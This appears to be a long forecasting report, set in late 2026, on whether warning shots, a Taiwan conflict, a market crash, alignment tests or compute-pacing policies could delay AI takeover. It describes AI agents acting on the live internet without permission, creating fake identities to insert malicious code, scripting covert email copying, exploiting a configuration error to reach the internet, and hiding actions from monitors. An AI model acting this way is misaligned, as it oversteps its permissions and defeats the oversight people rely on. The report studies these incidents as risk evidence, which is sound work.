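- In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, agents acted on the live internet without permission in 10 of 122 runs. One created fake identities to get malicious code into a public software project, according to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*.
- Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).
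- AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website.
- An OpenAI agent wrote scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an outsider, but never ran them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

OpenAI responded in August by pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). It restarted training within weeks. In September, one of its research models exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. That pause ended on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

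OpenAI used the second pause to cut its training environments off from the internet. It then had teams of its own agents try to break out. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the agents found new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were meant to be isolated. OpenAI says it fixed these flaws. METR and Redwood Research separately found a weakness that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told the two groups it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

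In late September, OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. By November, Epoch AI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra. The newer model may be safer, but shelving GPT-6.1 didn't stop the series for long.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from improving its models to projects such as alignment. The company has also paused general releases of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

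Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay, so the delay is only partial evidence that warning shots work. He also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

The US government asked companies to regulate themselves, and six signed the White House accord, a one-page commitment to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The companies met officials again on 3 December and agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

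A federal task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is considering whether to make companies report AI incidents. Its report is due around the start of February 2027, but Clayton has already said he doesn't want to hold developers back. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers, and it can compel companies to cooperate.

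The United States and China agreed in September to begin a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The talks aim to set up a direct channel for the two countries to warn each other of serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi, meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. He also said the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). A warning channel could save days in an emergency, but it doesn't slow AI development in either country.

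By early December, the companies had set every limit on AI development themselves and could lift any of them whenever they liked. Still, two leading developers gave up weeks in a close race even though no law required it. A worse incident would presumably prompt a stronger response.

### Would a bigger warning be enough?

People would still have to notice a bigger warning. The UK institute isolated its machines within an hour of detecting unusual data transfers, while OpenAI took eight days to notice that something was wrong. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept up with what AI can do. Christiano, quoted in thezvi, thinks risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough to detect when things start to go wrong.

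People might also disagree about whether AI was to blame. Transluce, a research lab that examined the attack on the Canadian website, saw tactics like those of OpenAI's agents but would not confidently attribute the attack to OpenAI. AND Magazine reported that after recent outages halted US flights, officials insisted no foreign government was behind the outages, and senators were still demanding to know the cause. Nothing suggests that AI caused those outages, but if it had, arguing about the cause could have used up much of the time for a response.

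Even a government that was sure might not be able to act quickly. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that US authorities could not lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI system fast enough. If the companies involved didn't act voluntarily, officials would probably have to go to court. They would also have to find the right data centre, and backup power could keep it running. In two recent events, data centres kept operating after losing their grid connection.

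Repeated small incidents may make people less alarmed. Gwern, who writes about AI and forecasting, describes how this leads to industrial accidents. Workers see a fault, nothing terrible happens, and they get used to it until several faults coincide. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that this has already happened with AI. Around 2010, people sometimes said that the world would take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. AI systems have since done both in tests, and development has continued.

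*What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study in which people sceptical about AI risk said that a series of incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage would raise their estimate of the risk only from 0.10% to 0.25%. The small increase may reflect stubbornness or, as the post allows, the sceptics may have expected the public to react strongly and so reduce the danger. If so, their answer supports the hope that warning shots could help avert disaster.

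The activist's essay *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that an incident changes minds only if people already believe that such an event would prove the danger, recognise it quickly, and can see what to do next. Advance agreement would help with all three. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* proposes five severity levels for losses of control to help policymakers recognise when to intervene.

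Scientists have stopped research before without waiting for a disaster. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed on safety rules, and the US government issued guidelines in 1976. But this work differed from AI in three ways: few laboratories could do it, most of them depended on public grants, and there was not yet much money in it.

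Covid is a discouraging example, and the post about sceptics cites it as one. The pandemic killed at least seven million people, yet governments took more than five years to adopt a treaty on preventing the next one, and the United States stayed out. But the first months of the pandemic are more relevant to a takeover before the end of 2028 than the years afterwards. Many governments shut down much of their economies within weeks of seeing hospitals fill up. Emergency restrictions on AI that lasted as long as Covid restrictions did in many countries could cover most of the period to the end of 2028, even if governments learned no lasting lessons.

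A shock can also speed up a race. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* uses Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in 1957, as an example of an event that changed institutions. Americans had thought they led the world in technology, and they took the satellite as a reason to go faster. Within a year they had founded NASA and increased spending on science. According to BetaKit, Christiano said that many people found October's surge of AI-produced mathematics "an extremely alarming warning shot", but a government could equally see it as proof that it must get the best AI before its rivals.

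More incidents like those of 2026 are almost certain before the end of 2028. An incident that caused mass casualties or was unmistakably an attempt to seize power is much less likely, perhaps a one-in-four chance, though there is little evidence for any estimate. Without enforcement, the resulting pause might last weeks, as in 2026. If many people died, it could plausibly last a year or two. But an incident that severe might require AI that can already copy itself and survive outside its developer's control, so it could come too late to prevent a takeover.

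### A war or blockade over Taiwan

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced processors. Its share is often put at about 90%, but that figure predates TSMC's mass production in Arizona. A blockade could stop exports, and a war could destroy the factories. The Arizona factory could not fill the gap for years, partly because Taiwan also does much of the specialised packaging that joins processors to memory.

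China has not invaded or fully blockaded the main island since the two sides separated in 1949. There is a simple rule, due to the mathematician Laplace, for estimating the chance of something that hasn't happened in n years. It gives the chance of its happening in the next m years as

m / (n + m + 1).

After 77 years without a war over Taiwan, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 2/80, or 2.5%, chance of one in the next two years. The rule doesn't account for China's much stronger armed forces or the growing strategic value of chips, so roughly 5–10% may be more realistic. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, which is mildly reassuring.

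A blockade would stop the supply of new chips, but existing data centres would keep running because their chips last for years. Companies could also move chips from serving customers to research. A company that used a quarter of its chips for research could quadruple its research computing by switching the rest. OpenAI's total computing grew by about that much in a year.

Based on the earlier calculation about slower compute growth, AI progress would slow by roughly 60% of the historical rate if physical compute stopped growing while algorithms kept improving 3x a year. A company already progressing at twice the historical rate would slow to about 1.4 times that rate, so it would need 17 months instead of 12 to make two years' worth of historical progress. The delay would be longer if research depends heavily on new chips for experiments.

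The shortage would also take some time to begin, because chips and servers that had already left Taiwan would keep arriving at data centres. How long it lasted would depend on the damage. Exports could recover within months of a blockade, but new factories take years to build.

A war over Taiwan could delay takeover-capable AI but make the first such systems less safe. A government at war would want AI for hacking, drones and planning, and would have less patience with safety tests. The United States and China would probably also stop talking to each other about AI incidents. A company that had promised to slow down might reasonably decide that its promise no longer applied.

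### A financial crash

AI investment already looks shakier than it did in the summer. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* that voters backed limits on data centres in the November midterm elections and that AI shares fell sharply. On 20 November, the S&P 500 index of large US companies dropped 3.7%, leaving it more than 10% below its October peak. Nvidia's shares fell 14% that day, according to The New Indian Express' *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and Nasdaq composite goes negative for the year*.

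HeadTopics' *S&P 500 enters correction as AI stock sell-off deepens* reports that investors expect the US central bank to raise interest rates in December, which could make borrowing more expensive for AI companies. Texas and Georgia have also elected governors who promised to stop new data centre construction. Analyst David Trainer of New Constructs thinks the bubble "has much further to go" before it finishes bursting, but fellow analyst Dan Ives of Yorkville Ives thinks investors are panicking.

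US shares have fallen by 20% or more about once every six years since 1945. At that rate, the chance of such a fall in the two years to the end of 2028 is about 30%, and it is probably higher when the market is already down about 10%. But a 20% fall wouldn't necessarily stop AI investment. That would probably take something closer to the dot-com crash, when the technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost more than three-quarters of its value between 2000 and 2002. The chance of a crash that cuts AI spending deeply before 2029 is perhaps 10–15%.

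Such a crash would mostly cancel data centres that don't exist yet. Since a large site takes about two years to build, a crash in mid-2027 would mainly reduce the computing power available in 2029. Owners would keep using the chips they already had as long as the income covered electricity and other running costs.

The leading companies also have reserves. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, one day before the worst of the sell-off. If it could use all of that money, it could pay for about two years of computing at its third-quarter rate of spending. The money would last less than a year if that spending kept growing fourfold each year, though Anthropic also has revenue.

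Earlier technology crashes did less damage to research than to share prices. Hundreds of internet companies closed after the dot-com crash, but research spending by US companies fell by only about 4% in 2002. Telephone companies had laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed, so the internet companies that survived had cheap capacity for years. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987 and AI funding dried up, but researchers at Bell Labs still trained a neural network to read handwritten postcodes in 1989, using methods that later became central to modern AI.

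Those researchers didn't need a billion-dollar computer, so a crash would hurt today's frontier research more. But it could also leave surviving developers with cheap second-hand chips. The effect on construction might last two or three years. In the short term, a crash would also pressure companies to skip safety work that delays sales. Amodei called Anthropic's recent delays in launching models "costly", and the company now has public shareholders.

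### A result that makes alignment checkable

A method that could reliably detect misalignment would reduce the chance of a takeover attempt even if AI reached the capability bar on schedule. Developers could test a model before giving it access to anything important, and retrain it or throw it away if it failed. Governments could also demand that each other's companies run the test.

Good behaviour alone wouldn't be enough evidence, because AI systems can tell when someone is testing them. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and the researcher Ege Erdil disagreed about how reassuring it is that current AI systems mostly seem nice.

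A better test would start with models whose aims the testers know but the investigators don't. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, one team trained a model to have a hidden objective, and four other teams tried to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth failed, but it could only talk to the model, while the others could inspect its inner workings and training data.

It would take many such successes to justify much confidence. If a method catches all n planted cases, that justifies 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than about 3/n of similar cases. After 30 successes in a row, it could still miss one misaligned model in ten. If it did, and if half of all new models were misaligned and it passed all the sound ones, about 9% of the models it passed would be misaligned. After 300 successes, that figure would fall to about 1%.

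These figures also depend on the assumption that planted aims resemble the aims that models develop by accident. Researchers could check this by using the method to predict misbehaviour before it happens. The July attack would have been a good trial, because about 700 agents joined in and about 500 didn't. A method that could have told the two groups apart in advance would deserve serious attention. It would also have to work on models with information about it, and on models more capable than those it was developed on.

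Nothing like this exists yet. According to Patel, Christiano thinks that better grading of AI's work will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The introduction to Christiano's lectures describes his centre's work as a theoretical backup plan in case today's methods fail completely.

AI itself might work out how to align models, and October's mathematical advances make that more plausible than it was. But nobody has yet precisely defined what it means for a model to be aligned, so AI has no theorem to prove. A decisive result before the end of 2028 seems unlikely, perhaps a 5% chance. Partial methods that catch many misaligned models are much more likely.

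Its benefits could last far longer than a pause or a chip shortage, because researchers would not forget how to do it. But a new kind of AI might require a new method, and every developer close to the capability bar would have to use the test, including those who expected their best model to fail.

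## Could companies and governments slow development on purpose?

Companies and governments could pace AI development without waiting for a disaster or a breakthrough. Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of development, but not ending it. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity for pacing through international coordination, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. But Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows what pacing means or how to implement it. The proposals range from one-year limits on how companies use their chips to a worldwide halt to frontier training that lasts decades.

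### What the proposals would limit

Christiano wants companies to stop improving their algorithms for now and work on security and alignment until both are ready for faster progress.

Amodei wants AI to keep improving, but more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that risk prevention needs time to keep up, though "progress will still seem fast". According to ANI, he called for external evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of development, and global cooperation. His second essay, published on 30 November, proposed laws requiring audited risk assessments, testing, and evaluators with access similar to that of employees, according to thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

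AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests four measures that the US government could impose:

- **A temporary pause.** Companies use all their compute to serve customers.
- **Minimum shares.** At least 70% of compute serves customers and 25% goes to safety research, which leaves 5% for making AI more capable.
- **An age limit.** Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help with AI research.
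- **A risk limit.** Outside assessors estimate the danger from each company, which must stay below a threshold such as a 1% existential risk per month.

Under the second measure, companies would have to publish almost all of their safety research. A company that secretly used this compute to improve its models would pay the full cost but share the benefits with its competitors. The age limit would matter most when AI was improving fast. If AI improved at four times the historical rate, a nine-month-old model would be behind by what used to be three years of progress.

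The risk limit shows how much danger these forecasters expect even with regulation. In their example, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% risk of irreversible takeover, and good regulation reduces it to about 40%. If three companies each ran a 1% risk per month, their combined risk would reach 40% in about 17 months.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a much more ambitious approach called Plan A, in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios, the authors believe people can delay superintelligence until the world is ready but can't prevent it forever.

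Yudkowsky and Soares want a full international halt. Under such an agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. People could keep using today's AI.

| Proposal | What it limits | Who enforces it | How others check | Time it aims to gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's pause | Better algorithms | Companies at first | Transparency and shared safety standards | Until security and alignment catch up |
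| Amodei's pacing | The rate of improvement | Companies, then the law | Outside evaluators and audits | Enough for risk prevention to keep up |
| US frontier pacing | Research compute, the AI used in research, or risk | US government | Auditors inside companies | About a year, unless China joins |
| Compute reallocation | The share of compute that makes AI more capable | Companies, then regulators | Audited public disclosures | About a year |
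| Plan A | Progress towards superintelligence | US and Chinese governments | Public research and monitored data centres | Ten years |
| Full halt | Large training runs and dangerous research | An international coalition | Chip tracking and inspections | Until superintelligence is safe to build, possibly decades |

### How compute reallocation would work

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) makes the most concrete domestic proposal. Companies would move chips from making AI more capable to serving customers and doing safety research, and would regularly publish how they used their chips. The table shows the paper's example of one company before and after the change.

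| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Making AI more capable | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle chips | 7% | 7% |

To produce these figures, a company would first log every job on its chips. The record of a research job would include its owner, code and data, the chips it used, and any other jobs or AI agents it started (Dean and Larsen, 2026, longer version on the proposal's website).

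The company would then measure its various chips in a common unit and have both AI and human reviewers sort the jobs. Experimenting with better algorithms, preparing training data and training stronger models all count as capabilities work, as does research that improves both safety and capabilities. Serving customers doesn't count unless the company feeds the results back into training.

About every two weeks, the company would publish the totals, its methods and an estimate of the error. It would also describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that used the compute it says did not improve capabilities. A third-party auditor would check the disclosure. Dean and Larsen want false reports to carry legal penalties, at first through the safety frameworks that California requires, and later through financial disclosures or new regulation.

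The random sample would be good at catching large-scale cheating, because jobs that use more compute are more likely to be picked. If a company had mislabelled 10% of this compute, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project 96% of the time. If it had mislabelled only 2%, a single sample would catch a mislabelled project 45% of the time, but six samples over three months would include at least one 97% of the time. Somebody would still have to recognise from the project's description that it was mislabelled.

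A company could also cheat outside the logs, for example by renting chips under another name. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, a company reporting 15% for capabilities might really be using 21%, which is still far below the 66% in the example.

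Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. The feedback equation from earlier makes this plausible. Cutting the share from 66% to 15% leaves 23% of the compute. Once AI does the research, the AI researchers have to run on those chips too, so the whole research input falls. With λ at 0.6, algorithms would improve at

0.23^0.6 ≈ 0.41

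times their previous pace, and a year's worth of progress would take almost two and a half years. The cap would probably have less effect while people did most of the research, judging by the guesses that the *AI 2027* team collected from researchers.

If takeover-capable AI would otherwise arrive in late 2027, a one-year delay would push it to late 2028. Larsen and Dean say the delay would most likely be "insufficient to prevent AI takeover" and should be used to set up a longer-lasting arrangement, such as Plan A.

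### Why Christiano wants to slow down now

Today's AI can't take over, and a pause is probably most useful close to the capability bar. But Christiano worries that companies that wait until then won't be able to slow down, because a model is a file that thieves can copy.

Suppose a company builds an AI that it considers too dangerous to use, and stops for six months to study it. If thieves have a 10% chance of stealing it each month, there is a 47% chance that they will have it by the end of the pause. If they steal it, the company must choose between continuing its tests while someone else uses the system and rushing ahead to protect itself. In remarks reprinted by thezvi, Christiano says that slowing down during a period of very rapid progress would therefore be "very costly and painful". A theft of the methods could do the same damage, which helps explain why he wants to pause algorithmic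 progress in particular.

If companies pause now, thieves can steal only today's models and methods while the companies improve their security. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that companies should probably keep development slow until their security, governance and risk management are good enough for them to slow down later, when it matters most. He thinks the risk of takeover would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses.

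Model theft appears to be a real problem. The AI Futures Project says that US companies are far from being able to keep out a major country's intelligence services. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* says it is entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing American models.

It is harder for Christiano to say when the pause should end. A company can tighten its security in a week, but its researchers will still know what they have already learned, and there is no agreed test for whether alignment is good enough. If the companies decide for themselves, commercial pressure could lead them to end the pause too early. If they must first be nearly certain that alignment is good enough, the pause could become the long halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want, which would need China's agreement.

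### Would China take the lead?

The usual objection to slowing development is that China would keep going and overtake the United States. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, estimated the American lead at only six to nine months, so "every month counts" (quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*).

But China's progress depends partly on America's. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that have already worked, and sometimes obtain secrets. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow so closely. The author concludes that limiting American companies' research would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. The AI Futures Project similarly estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American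 progress stopped completely. The United States could speed up again if China came close.

America also has far more chips than China. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the ratio at nine to one, while 80,000 Hours puts it at about 16 to one. Even at nine to one, American companies limited to using 15% of their compute to improve AI would have about twice as much for that work as Chinese companies using 66% of theirs.

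This comparison adds all the American companies together. If four companies split the American compute equally and China put all of its compute into one project, the Chinese project would have about twice as much research compute as each American company. Parrack considers this possibility as an objection to his argument. It is a good reason not to set a lower cap on the leading companies' research unless the government can loosen it quickly.

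The United States could also slow China down. On 16 November it introduced a rule requiring licences for overseas data centres that rent large numbers of advanced chips to Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips provide about a fifth of China's AI compute, but says the US Commerce Department may not enforce the rule.

Competition with China therefore limits how long the United States can slow down alone, but doesn't make slowing down pointless. Alignment may need more time than this limit allows. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. Lifland wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, followed by negotiations. If those failed, Lifland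 would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei seems to expect much more from a domestic slowdown.

### What happens when the pause ends

Progress could build up during a pause and arrive all at once when it ended. Suppose governments stopped large training runs for a year, but in that time companies still made their algorithms three times as efficient and doubled their supply of chips. The first training run after the pause could then use six times as much effective compute as the last one before it. People would have gained a year, but they would face a bigger jump between models than if nobody had paused.

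In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) therefore argues that pacing should slow algorithm research as well as training. This would also leave less unused progress for China to steal. Compute reallocation slows research because experiments count towards the cap.

Chips are harder to deal with. During a pause, companies might build many more data centres to serve customers, and a government that broke the agreement could switch those chips to research. Plan A includes a threat to destroy such a government's data centres, but Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that a delay of days in doing so could be fatal. A government planning to cheat could prepare troops to defend its data centres beforehand. As one remedy, Forethought considers keeping each country's armed forces away from its own data centres. Neither the United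 States nor China seems likely to agree to that by 2028.

Special chips might help slow development. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes a proposal to stop, for about ten years, making chips that can train frontier models. Manufacturers would instead make chips that can efficiently run only existing models. Data centres could then grow without adding much training capacity. Chips already in use could still train models, so somebody would have to monitor them.

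A constant cap would also delay AI at the wrong stage. The AI Futures Project expects most of the delay from fixed compute shares to come while AI is still relatively weak. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends limits that officials can adjust, so that AI advances slowly through the range of abilities where safety work is most useful. This is sensible in theory, but officials would have to recognise that range while companies had a strong incentive to say that AI hadn't reached it.

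### Could companies hide their progress?

Limits on training runs might not prevent discoveries made in small experiments, and limits on compute might not prevent advances that need hardly any. Even during a complete pause on research compute, people could still look for cheaper ways to run existing models.

Tests of ability could reveal some of this hidden progress, but a single measure can easily become outdated. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI published its own results to encourage others. But thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A speed limit based on perplexity would have missed most of OpenAI's progress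 in that period, which came from training models to reason.

Companies might also hide entire research projects. Lifland notes that even a rule against using new AI models for research requires auditors to account for every chip, since a company could run the forbidden models on unmonitored hardware. Auditors with wide access could probably check this within the United States, where they could interview staff and the government could punish false reports.

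An agreement with China would be much harder to verify. David (in Somerville) (2026), a LessWrong writer who says he is not an expert, concludes in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that the technical tools aren't ready. A treaty to stop training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. With better tools, the data centres could reopen. IFP recommends using the new US–China talks on AI to prepare verification measures, which would make a later deal easier to reach even if neither country wants one yet.

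### The slowdown in AI 2027

The best-known story of a successful slowdown is one ending of *AI 2027*. A leaked memo reveals evidence that OpenBrain's best model is misaligned, and a committee of officials and executives votes to slow down. Outside researchers help investigate the model, and OpenBrain turns it off and returns to older ones. The government uses emergency powers to transfer other American companies' chips to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%.

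OpenBrain then builds a series of safer models whose written reasoning people can follow. These models help it solve alignment within months. The United States keeps its lead over China, and humans remain in control.

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that this ending relies on "wildly optimistic miracles". A lot does have to go right. Someone has to discover the misalignment in time, officials have to believe the evidence, and researchers have to solve within months a problem they have worked on for years without success. If each had an independent 50% chance, all three would happen one time in eight. The story's writers also say they made optimistic assumptions about alignment and don't recommend many of the choices in it.

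The newer proposals depend less on luck. Companies that started pacing development now wouldn't need a leaked memo to persuade them, and a ten-year agreement would give researchers far more than a few months. Compute reallocation alone would leave the last of the three problems mostly unsolved, because the extra year it provides would still be a short time to align superintelligence.

### Who would agree to it?

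A company that slows down alone risks losing customers, investors and researchers to its competitors. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. Verified disclosures could make a joint slowdown easier, because each company could see whether the others were keeping their promises.

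Reallocation also costs less than stopping. In the example above, the company would have 2.7 times as much compute for customers. Demand for AI was already growing faster than supply, so the company could probably sell much of the extra compute. It would still fall behind any competitor that refused to take part.

By 4 December 2026, no leading company appeared to have adopted the proposed 15% cap. Companies had paused temporarily and signed the voluntary White House accord, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he hoped the field could agree on common limits. Amodei had rejected a full pause. Companies were also struggling to keep the promise of outside evaluators. Mowshowitz writes that they weren't giving evaluators the full access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets.

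Nautilus reported that the US and Chinese governments had so far refused to slow AI through regulation. Polling cited by 80,000 Hours found much more support for slowing it among Americans. Four in five wanted to keep AI safety rules even if they slowed development, and 67% thought AI was advancing too quickly, while 2% thought it was advancing too slowly.

Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate in November, so a bill with their full support would need only four more senators to reach the 60 votes required to overcome a filibuster. But Trump strongly opposes both binding AI regulation and slowing AI development. Overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even if every Democrat voted for the bill, it would also need up to 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

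Weaker measures have better prospects. A Democratic and a Republican representative have introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would put outside evaluators inside frontier companies. OpenAI supports it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Bogen, who studies AI governance at the Center for Democracy & Technology, warns that outside testers can't change a company's behaviour unless something else forces the company to act on their findings.

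80,000 Hours thinks Congress could also require companies to protect their models from theft before training more powerful ones. Such a law could win support from politicians who care mainly about competition with China, and it would enforce part of Christiano's proposal. If companies took a year to meet the standard, the law would also slow them down without anyone having to vote for a pause.

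## How do forecasters weigh these possibilities against rapid takeover?

Christiano's forecast already allows for some slowdown. He told Patel that the risk of an AI takeover in the next year looks "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He would put it significantly above 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them much.

In his first lecture, Christiano said the risk of a takeover within three years was high. If people built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he thought whether AI took over would be "something like a coin flip". In the second lecture, he said there was material risk even within six to 18 months, according to BetaKit.

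### What the rest of the probability means

Christiano estimates a one-in-three chance that superintelligence arrives within a year if nobody slows down. He expects much of the three-year risk to come after the first year, so most of the other two-thirds is the chance that superintelligence arrives after late 2027, possibly in 2028.

The gap between one in three and 10% may exist because developers might slow down, or because a superintelligent AI might not try to take over, might try and fail, or might succeed only after the year ended. Christiano has pointed to the first possibility, saying he hopes the real risk is much lower than 50% because people won't develop AI in the very fastest way.

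Multiplying one third by one half to get 17% does not give the risk of takeover within a year. The one-half estimate has no deadline, and it already includes futures in which superintelligence takes longer than a year. It also assumes the fastest and easiest development possible, while the one-third estimate assumes only that nobody slows down.

Some invented numbers show how far off the multiplication could be. Suppose the chance of an eventual takeover is 80% if superintelligence arrives within a year, because nobody has time to prepare, and 35% otherwise. The overall chance is then

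1/3 × 0.80 + 2/3 × 0.35 = 0.50,

which matches the coin flip. But the chance that superintelligence arrives within a year and leads to a takeover is 1/3 × 0.80, or 27%. Even that is not the risk of takeover within a year, because the AI might take power later.

### Forecasts side by side

Even among people who work on AI safety, few expect a takeover within months, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Most think such extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away.

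Some of the numbers in the next table come from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict. It often compares subject experts with superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting competitions. The zero comes from the commentator Prakash Narayanan, who debated Shapira in *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*.

| Forecaster | Event | Condition | Forecast | Source |
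|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, November 2026 | Takeover within a year | None | About 10% | Patel |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Misaligned AI in control in a couple of years | Companies don't slow down substantially | Probable | Patel |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Humans lose control during 2027 | None | Realistic but unlikely | thezvi |
| Greenblatt, August 2026 | Some form of takeover by 2040 | None | 35–40% | Online summary of Dwarkesh Podcast |
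| Prakash Narayanan, 2026 | Doom by 2050 | None | 0% | Shapira |
| Experts, 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | None | 3% | FRI tournament |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | None | 0.38% | FRI tournament |

The FRI numbers are for extinction, not takeover. They also cover the rest of the century, so the gap between the superforecasters' estimates and Christiano's is even larger than it looks.

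Patel gives no probability for an AI takeover. In an October interview quoted in Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026), he said it was "very plausible" that AI would take over if it vastly outmatched humanity and was still as willing to deceive people as it is now. A month later, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that he expected AI as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

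Most of the precise forecasts are about capability. None of those in the next table includes the chance that AI would attempt a takeover.

| Forecaster | Event | Condition | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence within a year | No slowdown | About 1 in 3 | Patel |
| Lifland, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Median 2027 | thezvi |
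| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% | Lifland and colleagues |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | SAR in 2027 | None stated | Under 50%, but not far under | thezvi |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Software intelligence explosion within about three years | None stated | Over 50% | Patel |
| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | Software intelligence explosion within about three years | None stated | 10–20% | Patel |
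| Patel, November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | None stated | By 2030, plausibly 2027 | Patel |
| Greenblatt, August 2026 | Full automation of AI research | None stated | Median 2030 or 2031 | Dwarkesh Podcast |
| Alexander, by June 2026 | AI can do 90% of knowledge work | None stated | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 | *My AI Opinions* |

Greenblatt and Alexander gave their forecasts before METR published its study of Anthropic, so both might choose earlier dates now.

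Subtracting one forecast date from another can also give a misleading estimate of the time between two events. Greenblatt told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he expected AI to beat all humans on the job around 2033, two or three years after it fully automated AI research. But he said that once he saw full automation, he would expect AI to beat all humans within about a year.

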